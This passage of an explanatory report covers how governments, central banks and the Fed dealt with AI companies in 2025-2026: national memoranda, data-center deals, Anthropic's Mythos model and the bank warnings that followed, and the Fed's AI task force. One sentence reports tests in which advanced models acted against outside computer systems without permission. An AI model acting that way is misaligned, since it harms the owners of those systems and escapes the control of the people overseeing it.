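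Outsiders can't easily check the rest. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether the three companies had agreed to measurable deliverables, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the published texts (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), which contain no numerical targets. Early access for safety testers may be the most valuable thing Britain gets. But in a January 2026 answer on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shown the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3, Narayan said the government does not give "a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament).

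### The investment that did not arrive

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It planned to work with Nvidia and the British start-up Nscale to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England, and eventually up to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI paused the project in April 2026.

OpenAI said it would go ahead with its paused Stargate UK data center when "regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) pointed out that the company was also cutting its spending plans before a share listing. Naming regulation as an obstacle gives a company some leverage, because ministers who want the data center then have a reason to change the rules. Outsiders cannot tell how much regulation mattered to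 the decision.

OpenAI apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project, according to a Guardian investigation described in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026). The British government may be as much to blame. *UK Stargate project exposed as an empty promise* (Ifeng, 2026), a Chinese summary, reports that sources told the Guardian officials had hurriedly brought OpenAI and Nscale together before Trump's arrival because they needed a big announcement. If the sources are right, OpenAI was doing the government a favour by lending its name. The same summary says that £20 billion of the £30 billion in "potential" investment the government advertised was hypothetical.

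In October, Microsoft confirmed that it too had pulled out of a British data center deal with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched a standard offer for such partnerships, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs it. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to a paid version of ChatGPT, and Osborne has courted Canada for data centers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. Anthropic has made similar agreements, including a memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) published in April.

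Chile's agreement with OpenAI is modest. The company and the science ministry will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and help start-ups. A joint team will decide later what each side provides. Chile already had an AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries, so OpenAI may do more to speed up existing work than to shape new policy.

The US Commerce Department supports the Chilean partnership through a programme that promotes exports of American AI, and OpenAI is one of that programme's "anchor" partners. A small country that signs with OpenAI is therefore also taking part in US export policy.

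### Hosting the computers in the United Arab Emirates

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi under a framework between their governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named the Emirati company G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt data center complex costing $30 billion.

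The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The chips still needed export approval from Washington, which Altman could not provide. Washington did not authorise a large shipment to G42 until November 2025, six months after the announcement.

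Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, OpenAI's local partner. His family therefore controls both the state and the company, which makes decisions quick and outside scrutiny difficult.

Construction is complete on the first two buildings of the UAE-US AI campus, which have 200 megawatts of capacity, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers still have to test the equipment before it can go into full service. The two buildings account for only 4% of the campus's planned capacity, but that is far more than Stargate UK has built.

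The campus also made the UAE more of a target. A country that wants local computers as protection from foreign pressure may have to defend them against attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE itself. Emirati officials are now considering spreading the remaining capacity across several sites, putting some of it underground and adding air defences.

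In November 2026, after Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, the emirate signed four more agreements with OpenAI, including a five-year one to spread AI through government, business and education. Only one government pilot was running at the time, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). The pilot uses AI to check food import applications against regulations, and officials still make the final decisions.

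### National companies in France and Canada

In February 2025 Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The French state also helps Mistral in more substantial ways. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in the company. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the military and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on computers under French control. The agreement sets the terms for later orders, and the announcement gave no price.

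This comes closer to local control than anything in Britain's memoranda. If the US government barred foreigners from using American frontier models, French officers could keep using Mistral's. Those would probably be weaker than the American models, but that may not matter much for sorting documents or translating intercepted messages.

Still, Mistral depends on the United States for hardware. The data center it announced in 2025 near Paris was to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. An American export ban would leave the existing chips running but could prevent Mistral from training its next generation of models. National companies also lobby their own governments. France's resistance to strict EU rules in 2023 helped Mistral. A minister who has invested public money and prestige in a company may find it hard to regulate that company.

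Canada put more public money directly into its company, Cohere. In December 2024 it promised Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing capacity in a new Canadian data center that CoreWeave, an American company, was to run. The money therefore supports a Canadian developer but also pays an American supplier, and Canada gets local computers and models without full local control. In August 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a memorandum with Cohere to look for uses for AI in public services.

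Cohere also has a memorandum with Britain, as Narayan mentioned in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Middle-sized countries that cannot each afford a frontier lab may be able to reduce their dependence on the United States more cheaply by buying from one another. But neither Cohere nor Mistral has matched the strongest American models, and it is hard to tell from public announcements how much officials in Canada or France use either company's models.

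### How China's leaders treat founders

On February 17, 2025, Xi Jinping received the heads of leading private companies in Beijing. They included Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Ren Zhengfei of the telecoms and chip company Huawei, Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Xi promised support for private business and told the executives to serve the country. State media reported on the event, but the participants signed no agreement.

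Investors studied the pictures for signs of favour. Robin Li, the founder of the search and AI company Baidu, was not in them, and its Hong Kong shares fell by about 7% that day. Jack Ma's presence was a kind of pardon for a speech in October 2020 in which he had criticised financial regulators. Within two weeks of the speech, they had stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history.

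A Chinese founder is much less free to refuse the government than Amodei was to refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic sued and won in one of two courts, while Ant's founder largely disappeared from public life for months. In China, companies must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. State bodies also have a say in decisions at parts of some large technology companies through small "golden shares".

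Since the meeting, the party has offered private companies both support and instructions. A law that took effect in May 2025 promises them equal treatment and requires them to uphold the party's leadership. That August, the government set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027. Officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, although many engineers preferred them to Chinese ones. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, even though it had moved to Singapore.

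But the leadership also needs the founders. Liang was a little-known fund manager until DeepSeek, with limited access to chips, built models that came close to the best American ones. He got his seat because of what his company could do, as Amodei did at the White House in 2023. Founders may also influence policy in private, though published accounts of such meetings contain almost no evidence of it.

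### Capability now, dependence later

Governments have mostly practical reasons to sign with an American company. They get a frontier model immediately, for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to train one, and their officials learn how to use it. Britain's testers may also see a model's dangers before the public does. Waiting for a domestic equivalent could take years and leave citizens with worse services in the meantime.

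A government may also hope for some say in how the company behaves, but the evidence that it gets one is much weaker. None of the three British memoranda gives the government a say over a model's release, price or withdrawal. When Anthropic switched off its two best models in June 2026, its memorandum gave Britain no right to keep them. Officials with early access might influence a company by persuading it to fix a fault, but the secrecy about testing makes this hard to confirm.

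Critics also worry about companies' influence on governments. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argued that regulators who come to depend on a company's tools may favour it in their decisions. The memoranda have led to so little use of these tools that they can hardly have caused this yet. The risk will come from ordinary contracts, as departments build their work around one model and officials lose the habit of doing it another way.

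A government can reduce that risk by using several suppliers and keeping its data in formats that any model can read. If an export order covered every American company, it would also need a downloaded or domestic model that could do the essential work, even if less well.

American models therefore seem a sensible choice for services that could stop for a month without serious harm, such as career advice. They are riskier for defence or welfare payments unless a tested replacement is ready. The UAE depends more on American AI than Britain does, but the United States also has more to lose there, including Emirati investment in America and an ally that has given up Chinese technology.

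### Why a leader may prefer the chief executive to Washington

Governments that negotiate with the United States over technology usually negotiate over other issues too. Britain and the United States signed a technology pact in September 2025 covering research, nuclear energy and exports of "chips, data centers, and models" (The White House, *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*). That December, DSIT (2025) credited it with more than £24 billion of private investment commitments in a single month. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), the deal fell through almost immediately because of disputes over food standards, online safety and Britain's 2% tax on large digital companies' revenue from British users.

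A chief executive can offer a new office, a trial or a discount without bringing in unrelated trade issues such as beef, and can often decide within weeks. Macron's one-to-one meetings with executives at Évian gave him a chance to make requests that would have become trade disputes if he had put them to Trump.

This route fails when the company doesn't control what the leader wants. Amodei could not promise Macron access to Claude while the American order was in force, and Altman could not license Nvidia's chips for Abu Dhabi. It also fails when the company changes its plans, because a prime minister cannot enforce a memorandum.

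Governments that deal directly with AI chief executives cannot entirely avoid Washington's demands. In its memorandum with Britain, Google DeepMind agreed to support the goals of the US–UK technology pact. Google also pays Britain's digital tax, which the Trump administration wants Britain to abolish. By August 2026, the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was reportedly willing to discuss the tax with the United States, though his government wanted to keep it until an international replacement was in place.

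## Why did central bankers start dealing with AI companies?

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington and warned them about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic had announced that day. They had called the meeting at short notice.

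Central bankers came to AI companies with worries about the financial system, whereas heads of government had mostly wanted investment and technology since 2025. A model that finds flaws in software could help criminals stop banks from making payments, and a fall in the price of AI shares could spread losses through the financial system. The Fed also takes advice on what AI may do for productivity.

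### From a software flaw to a missing payment

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read or change data. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when told to. Engineers with no security training asked it for such a flaw in the evening and had a working attack by morning, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo to clients. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general progress in programming and reasoning, so other labs' models would probably acquire it too.

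Unlike a flaw in one bank's website, a flaw in an operating system affects thousands of banks at once, because they buy from the same few suppliers and rent computers from the same few cloud companies. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, airlines and hospitals. That was an accident, and CrowdStrike helped its customers recover, but an attacker exploiting an equally widespread flaw could choose the worst moment and try again after the first repair.

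Repairs take time because a bank has to find every machine that runs the faulty program, check that the correction, or patch, doesn't break anything else, and install it when few customers need the system. Releasing a patch also gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was, which makes unpatched machines easier targets. In April, Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws and that developers had repaired fewer than 1% of them.

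An outage at one bank can stop payments at others whose computers are working, because banks use the money that comes in during the day to make their own payments. Suppose bank A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100, and each has 20 in cash. On a normal day, each bank can clear its debt by paying 20 to the next bank five times. But if a fault leaves A able to receive money but not send it, B pays its 20 to C and has nothing left. C then has 40, which it pays to A. All 60 is now stuck at A, while B still owes 80 and C still owes 60.

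A central bank can solve this by lending B 80. B can then pay C in full, C can pay A in full, and B can repay the loan once A recovers. The Fed did something similar in November 1985, when it lent the Bank of New York more than $20 billion overnight after a software fault stopped the bank from passing on government bonds it had paid for.

Lending depends on accurate records of who owes what. Britain's National Risk Register, a list of emergencies the government plans for, includes an attack that overwrites data on financial infrastructure's hard drives. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that restoring the systems could take years, and that people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw enough money to threaten the whole financial system. Other banks would also have reason to withhold payments from a bank that might be unable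 to record them. A central bank could create as much money as it liked and still not know whom to lend it to. This is the worst case, and most outages end within hours.

### The warning at the Treasury

Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an advocacy group for the biggest banks. Bessent and Powell called in Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his bank may have needed the warning least because Anthropic had already given it the model.

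Press accounts of the meeting don't mention anyone from Anthropic attending. An anonymous source in a Reuters report, published by Claims Journal as *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), said the company had briefed officials and people in the industry before the release. Bessent and Powell were therefore passing on a warning that came largely from the model's maker. Anthropic benefits when people believe its products are extraordinarily capable, but it was also giving up sales by keeping Mythos from most customers. That makes the warning more credible, although restricting access can also be good advertising.

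Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about the whole financial system, rather than continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The Treasury and the Fed were relying on Anthropic's account of the risk to banks while the Pentagon still treated the company as a danger to the armed forces.

The Fed runs several payment systems, so it also had its own computers to protect. Threats to American payment systems helped prompt Bessent's concern about AI, and banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). The Fed's largest system, Fedwire, moves more than $4 trillion on an average business day. In February 2021, an operational error at the Fed disrupted Fedwire and other services for several hours. Recovery from an attack would probably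 take longer, because staff would have to make sure the intruder was gone before restarting anything.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple and Google. The programme let members look for and fix flaws in important software before criminals had similar tools. Roughly 50 organisations had access at first, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI*, or about 40, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The lower figure probably leaves out the partners Anthropic named at the launch. In June, Anthropic added more than 150 organisations across 15 countries.

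The Fed still had no access in mid-July. Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, told senators at his confirmation hearing on April 21 that the Fed should be forward-looking about models like Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). On July 15, Warsh, by then the chairman, told Senator Jack Reed at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, "We are not the deciders as to who has access." He said he had been asking authorities across the government to give the Fed and other institutions access to a range of new models. A week later the Fed declined to comment, and it was unclear whether he had succeeded.

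Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members and presented the limited release as its own decision. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, described a bigger role for the government, telling Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Both accounts could be true if officials asked for something Anthropic already intended to do.

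The White House seems to have slowed federal agencies' adoption of Mythos. In June, agencies' technology chiefs still lacked clear directions on how to obtain and use the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, got full access only around June 10, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic had said two months earlier that it was discussing the model with CISA.

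June's export-control order also gave the Commerce Department a say over the updated Mythos 5, but it cannot explain why the Fed lacked the earlier version in April and May. Warsh's appeals to other authorities suggest he thought the obstacle was in the government, but he did not say who, if anyone, had turned him down.

The gap was embarrassing for an institution that had just told banks to hurry, but it is less clear how dangerous it was. The Fed presumably uses much of the same commercial software as everyone else, so it benefits when Microsoft or Google finds and fixes a flaw. Programs the Fed wrote itself are more of a problem, because outside companies are not checking them.

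Smaller banks faced a similar disadvantage. JPMorgan could use Mythos on its own programs from April, while a regional bank outside the project had to wait for its suppliers' patches. Anthropic had sensible reasons to keep the group small, because every new user increases the risk of the model leaking, and a repair by a large software maker protects all its customers. Even so, a bank supervisor would normally want some say in which banks get protection first.

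### A fall in AI shares and debt

Central bankers also worry that AI companies' share prices could fall suddenly if revenue disappoints, a risk that does not depend on whether models can find software flaws. Investors have paid high prices for these shares, and companies have borrowed to build data centers. Estimates of AI-related spending range from 1.8% to 5% of American economic output, depending on what they include, according to The Record.

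A crash in share prices does not always cause a banking crisis. The Nasdaq Composite fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, but the United States had only a mild recession, because shareholders bore most of the losses. Debt is more dangerous because a borrower has to repay it whatever happens to the business, and a default passes the loss on to lenders. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of the money to come from outside the big technology companies, mostly as debt.

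Investors who buy shares with borrowed money, a practice called leverage, can turn a moderate fall into a large one. For example, a leveraged exchange-traded fund that promises twice the daily gain or loss on a group of shares needs a $200 million position if it has $100 million of investors' money. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $20 million, leaving it with $80 million of investors' money and a $180 million position. To keep its promise, it now needs a position of only $160 million, so it must sell $20 million into a falling market. When prices rise, it has to buy more, which helps push them higher.

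Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20 about these funds in August 2026. He was also concerned about AI companies and cloud providers investing in each other, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing capacity. If Anthropic's customers spent much less than expected, Google's stake would lose value and its rental income could be at risk. An investor who owned shares in both companies would therefore be less diversified than it seemed.

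In May 2024 the European Central Bank warned that widespread use of AI from a few suppliers could leave many banks exposed to the same failure and lead investors to behave alike. In November 2025 it warned that high valuations and a stock market concentrated in a few companies made a sharp correction in share prices more likely.

The cyber and market risks can grow together, because models can get better at finding software flaws while earning less than investors expect. Central banks have far more experience with market crashes than with cyberattacks. They can test whether a bank would survive a given fall in share prices and make it hold more capital if it would not. Regulators also make banks hold some capital against cyberattacks, but that capital only absorbs the financial loss and does not get the computers working again.

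### Warnings outside the United States

Canada's finance ministry, the Bank of Canada and bank executives met to discuss cybersecurity on April 10, three days after the Treasury meeting, and Mythos was on the agenda, according to Claims Journal. The Bank of England was planning a similar discussion with banks and insurers.

The Financial Stability Board was slower to change its message. Bailey's April letter to the G20 listed government bonds, asset valuations and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) as the three areas to watch, according to Mondo Visione (2026), a financial news site. His August 28 letter was the first that year to concentrate on AI, as Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* pointed out.

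In August, Bailey (2026) wrote in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that the "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders", as Roland (2026) reported in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*. Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern and told financial firms to prepare for several of them failing at once. He said they should also be able to rebuild their most important systems from "bare metal", starting with computers that have nothing installed.

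Bailey asked governments to make the safe release of models a priority, according to the Financial Stability Board (2026). He also noted that many countries lack safeguards on how companies develop and release advanced models. The request was unusual for a body of financial authorities, because most of its members do not regulate these companies. The board itself promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate.

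The letter came after tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute in which advanced models acted against outside computer systems without permission, according to The Record. In September, Bailey called for a way to switch AI off. A switch could work for a model that runs on its maker's computers, but it wouldn't stop one that people had already downloaded, as they can with many Chinese models.

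Switching off a model would also take it away from the people who use it for defence, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in June. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) also lost the model that month, amid the dispute over the supply-chain designation. Banks would need a tested replacement before a regulator could safely use Bailey's switch.

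Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described AI in September as both a danger and a benefit to banks, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Says AI Is Blessing and Threat to Bank Security* (2026).

### How much of this has happened

By the end of August, companies such as Microsoft were issuing many more patches, but there was no sign of attackers exploiting the newly disclosed flaws on a large scale. Mythos seems to have given attackers less practical help so far than officials feared in April.

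One of the most alarming public claims about Mythos also looks weaker on inspection. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An anonymous official later told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours in a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Warner may have known more than he could explain in public, but an intruder who finds a flaw also has to reach the machine, get past other defences and avoid notice.

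The lack of large attacks is still weak evidence that the model was harmless. Anthropic withheld Mythos itself from most people, and the repairs may have prevented attacks. Some intruders also stay hidden for months.

Serious disruption did reach American banks in November, probably because of hurried repairs. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week, as did Microsoft's email service and an internal NSA network. Officials ruled out a coordinated attack. A spokesperson for Warner blamed badly installed patches for the outages at the banks and the NSA, according to Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*. Bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same, according to anonymous sources cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. Moynihan then gave this explanation publicly and assured customers that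 their money was safe, as Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

The banks did have much more to repair, although this explanation also suits them because it makes an outage sound like a side effect of being careful. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Mythos exposed. Sullivan & Cromwell had told clients in April to expect more urgent patches, so the problem was foreseeable.

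Like the early steps of the dangerous sequence, the November outages involved widely shared software, rushed repairs and trouble at several banks at once. Customers had difficulty getting their money, but the outages did not reach the later steps, and there were no reports that banks had lost their records or stopped trusting one another's payments.

Bessent urged Americans to think of the outages as a kind of vaccine (Francis, 2026, *Trump Goon Mocked for His Bizarre Pep Talk on Outage Chaos*). Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, made the argument more carefully to Forlini. He compared the repairs to closing a cracked bridge and hoped that the number of patches would peak and then fall as companies fixed the underlying problems. That decline is plausible for old software but less certain for the large amounts of new code that companies now write with AI,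 which will have its own flaws.

### Depending on a company the central bank does not supervise

Fed examiners can inspect a bank's records and order it to change how it operates. A 1962 law also lets American bank regulators examine some outside companies that serve banks. The European Union went further in November 2025, when its financial regulators named 19 technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to finance and took on direct oversight of them.

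These powers cover what banks buy, so they are a poor fit for Mythos, which was a potential danger even to banks that had never bought anything from Anthropic. A supervisor can tell a bank to find a safer cloud provider, but neither the supervisor nor the bank can choose which model an attacker uses.

A central bank needs to know early what a new model can do, and to use the model on its own systems before attackers get something similar. American officials got this information in April because Anthropic chose to brief them. Another company might tell them less or tell them later. The government could have its own experts check what companies say about their models, but its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director in July after only three months.

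Paying AI companies for protection also creates an awkward relationship with them. Dimon compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The comparison is partly unfair, because the flaws were in the software before any model found them, but he was right that banks will pay more for AI to defend them as AI gets better at attacking them. A central bank that wants a lab's help while warning investors about AI share prices could be tempted to soften the warnings. Bailey raised both subjects in his August letter, which is evidence that this hasn't happened so far.

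The Fed's position also raises a question about its independence from politicians, because Warsh had to ask other parts of the government to help it get a tool to protect the payment system. There is no evidence that anyone made him wait for political reasons, and Trump had picked him for the job. But a future administration on worse terms with the Fed could use the same kind of delay to put pressure on it.

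Congress could remove that possibility by giving the operators of essential payment systems a legal right to early access to models with strong hacking abilities. This would probably be a small burden on the companies, since Anthropic added more than 150 organisations to Glasswing in June. The Fed would still need enough skilled people to act on the results. Bank of America suffered an outage even with about 4,000 people working on its repairs.

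## Who advises the Federal Reserve on AI, and with what interests?

On November 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve held a one-day conference in San Francisco on AI, productivity and jobs. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-leads a Fed task force on the subject, described how he expected AI to affect the economy. Charles "Chad" Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic and another of the task force's three leaders, sat in the audience and did not speak. Brown (2026) reported in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* that Andreessen said this was because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Anthropic's shares began trading three days after the conference.

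Fed officials had worried in April about cyberattacks on banks. In San Francisco they wanted help with their main job, setting interest rates.

### Why interest rates depend on AI

Congress has told the Fed to pursue stable prices, which the Fed defines as 2% inflation, and maximum employment. When workers produce more per hour, companies can raise pay without raising prices, so faster productivity growth tends to lower inflation. Warsh, the Fed's chairman, has argued that AI could lower inflation in this way and might allow lower interest rates.

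But data centers use chips, electricity and copper long before they raise productivity. In July, Warsh said that investment in AI-related equipment and software had grown by nearly 20% in a year (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). In October, American smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record, and several of Warsh's colleagues said that AI construction was adding to inflation (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026). Warsh did not mention inflation in his San Francisco speech.

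Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, described three possible futures, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) summarises. In the best, growth stays high and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In another, growth is high but automation pushes up unemployment. In the last, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. Lower interest rates would help in a slump, when customers are spending too little, but would do much less for a bookkeeper whose skills employers no longer want.

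### How a wrong productivity estimate leads to a wrong interest rate

The Fed tries to judge whether the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain without rising inflation. Economists call the sustainable level potential output, and the difference between it and actual output the output gap. Nobody can observe potential output directly, so the Fed estimates it, partly from productivity growth.

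Suppose the Fed follows a simple rule, similar to one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = neutral rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. In an illustrative example, inflation is 2%, the neutral rate is 1%, and actual output equals potential output. AI then raises the growth of potential output from 2% to 3% a year, and actual output also grows by 3%. The two remain equal, so the right interest rate is 1 + 2 = 3%.

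The Fed has not noticed the change and still thinks potential output is growing by 2%. After a year, it sees output about 1% above potential and sets the rate at 3.5%. After three years, it sees a gap of about 3% and sets the rate at 4.5%, which puts people out of work to prevent inflation that would not have happened anyway.

| Illustrative case | Gap the Fed sees | Rate it sets | Right rate if the neutral rate stays at 1% | Right rate if the neutral rate rises to 2% |
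|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1% | 3.5% | 3% | 4% |
| After three years | 3% | 4.5% | 3% | 4% |

The last column accounts for a complication raised in November by Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair. If companies expect productivity to keep growing faster, they will want to borrow more to invest, which pushes up interest rates across the economy. The mistaken Fed's rate is then too low after one year and too high after three. An AI boom is therefore a weaker argument for low interest rates than it first appears. In *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026*, Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, also warned of "tension" over interest rates if productivity growth stays high.

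A real central bank would notice that inflation was not behaving as expected and correct itself, and Warsh has said he does not think such a rule can be relied on. But errors of this size are common. *Productivity and Employment*, a Money and Banking commentary co-written by the economist Stephen Cecchetti, reports that the average revision to the estimated output gap was 1.2 percentage points in 111 quarters since 1993. The estimates also tend to be wrong in the same direction for years. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has blamed the high inflation of the 1970s mainly on officials overestimating what the economy could produce and keeping policy too loose, which is the opposite of the mistake in the example.

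### The task force and its leaders

Warsh announced five task forces on June 17, 2026, to review how the Fed works. The one on productivity and jobs has to "assess the economic impact of new general-purpose technologies, including artificial intelligence", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Three people from outside the Fed lead it, with help from Fed staff:

- Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.
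- Jones studies economic growth and innovation.
- Asha Sharma is an executive vice president at Microsoft and runs its Xbox games business.

The task force reports to the Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed officials who set interest rates. Warsh hoped for recommendations by the end of the year but warned in October that some of the five task forces might be late. This task force had not published its report by the time of the San Francisco conference. Five days later, EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026) described the group as still undecided about who will gain from AI and how widely it will change employment.

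The task force leaders have access to the Fed but no vote. Axios' *Fed task forces are led by outsiders with chops* (2026) noted that their influence will depend on persuading the committee. Warsh said in his August speech at the Jackson Hole conference, *In Our Time*, that their recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions. Any influence will therefore appear later, probably in how officials estimate potential output, where people outside the Fed will find it hard to trace.

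### What the executives told Warsh

Andreessen told the conference that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic effects. He divided the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow ones, such as health care, education and housing. He said the slow ones "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", so AI may destroy fewer jobs than people fear but also add little to growth.

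This is an argument about how the economy works, and the Fed could test it by comparing AI's effects in heavily and lightly regulated industries. Other speakers brought figures from their own companies:

- Max Levchin, the chief executive of the lender Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%.
- Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, said the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year.
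- Erik Wexler, who runs the nonprofit health system Providence, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

Levchin's two figures are equivalent, because an engineer who does five times as much work for the same pay costs 80% less per feature. The effect on a whole company is much smaller. If engineering made up 10% of a company's costs, cutting those costs by 80% would reduce total costs by 8%.

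Collison's figure is more useful to a central bank because Stripe sees new businesses long before they appear in official statistics. But some of those businesses may have chosen Stripe over a competitor, and many new businesses never earn much. Wexler's example is some evidence against Andreessen's theory, since it comes from an industry Andreessen considers slow. Still, the hours saved raise measured productivity only if doctors treat more patients or the hospital needs fewer staff.

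These executives all know their businesses well and had no obvious reason to lie, but the Fed heard success stories that the companies chose themselves, with no comparison group and no companies where AI had failed.

### Altman's visit to the Fed

The Fed had consulted an AI chief executive before Warsh arrived. On July 22, 2025, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, interviewed Sam Altman at the Fed's conference in Washington on capital rules for large banks. Altman warned of a coming fraud crisis because AI can imitate voices that some banks still accept as proof of identity, and Bowman suggested that the Fed might work with OpenAI on the problem. Altman also predicted that AI would eliminate whole categories of jobs, such as customer support.

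The fraud warning was useful, and banks could check it by testing their own systems. But Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, which sells a way to prove online that someone is a real person, and OpenAI sells AI to companies that want to automate customer service. He stood to gain if his audience believed either prediction.

### Economic data from AI companies

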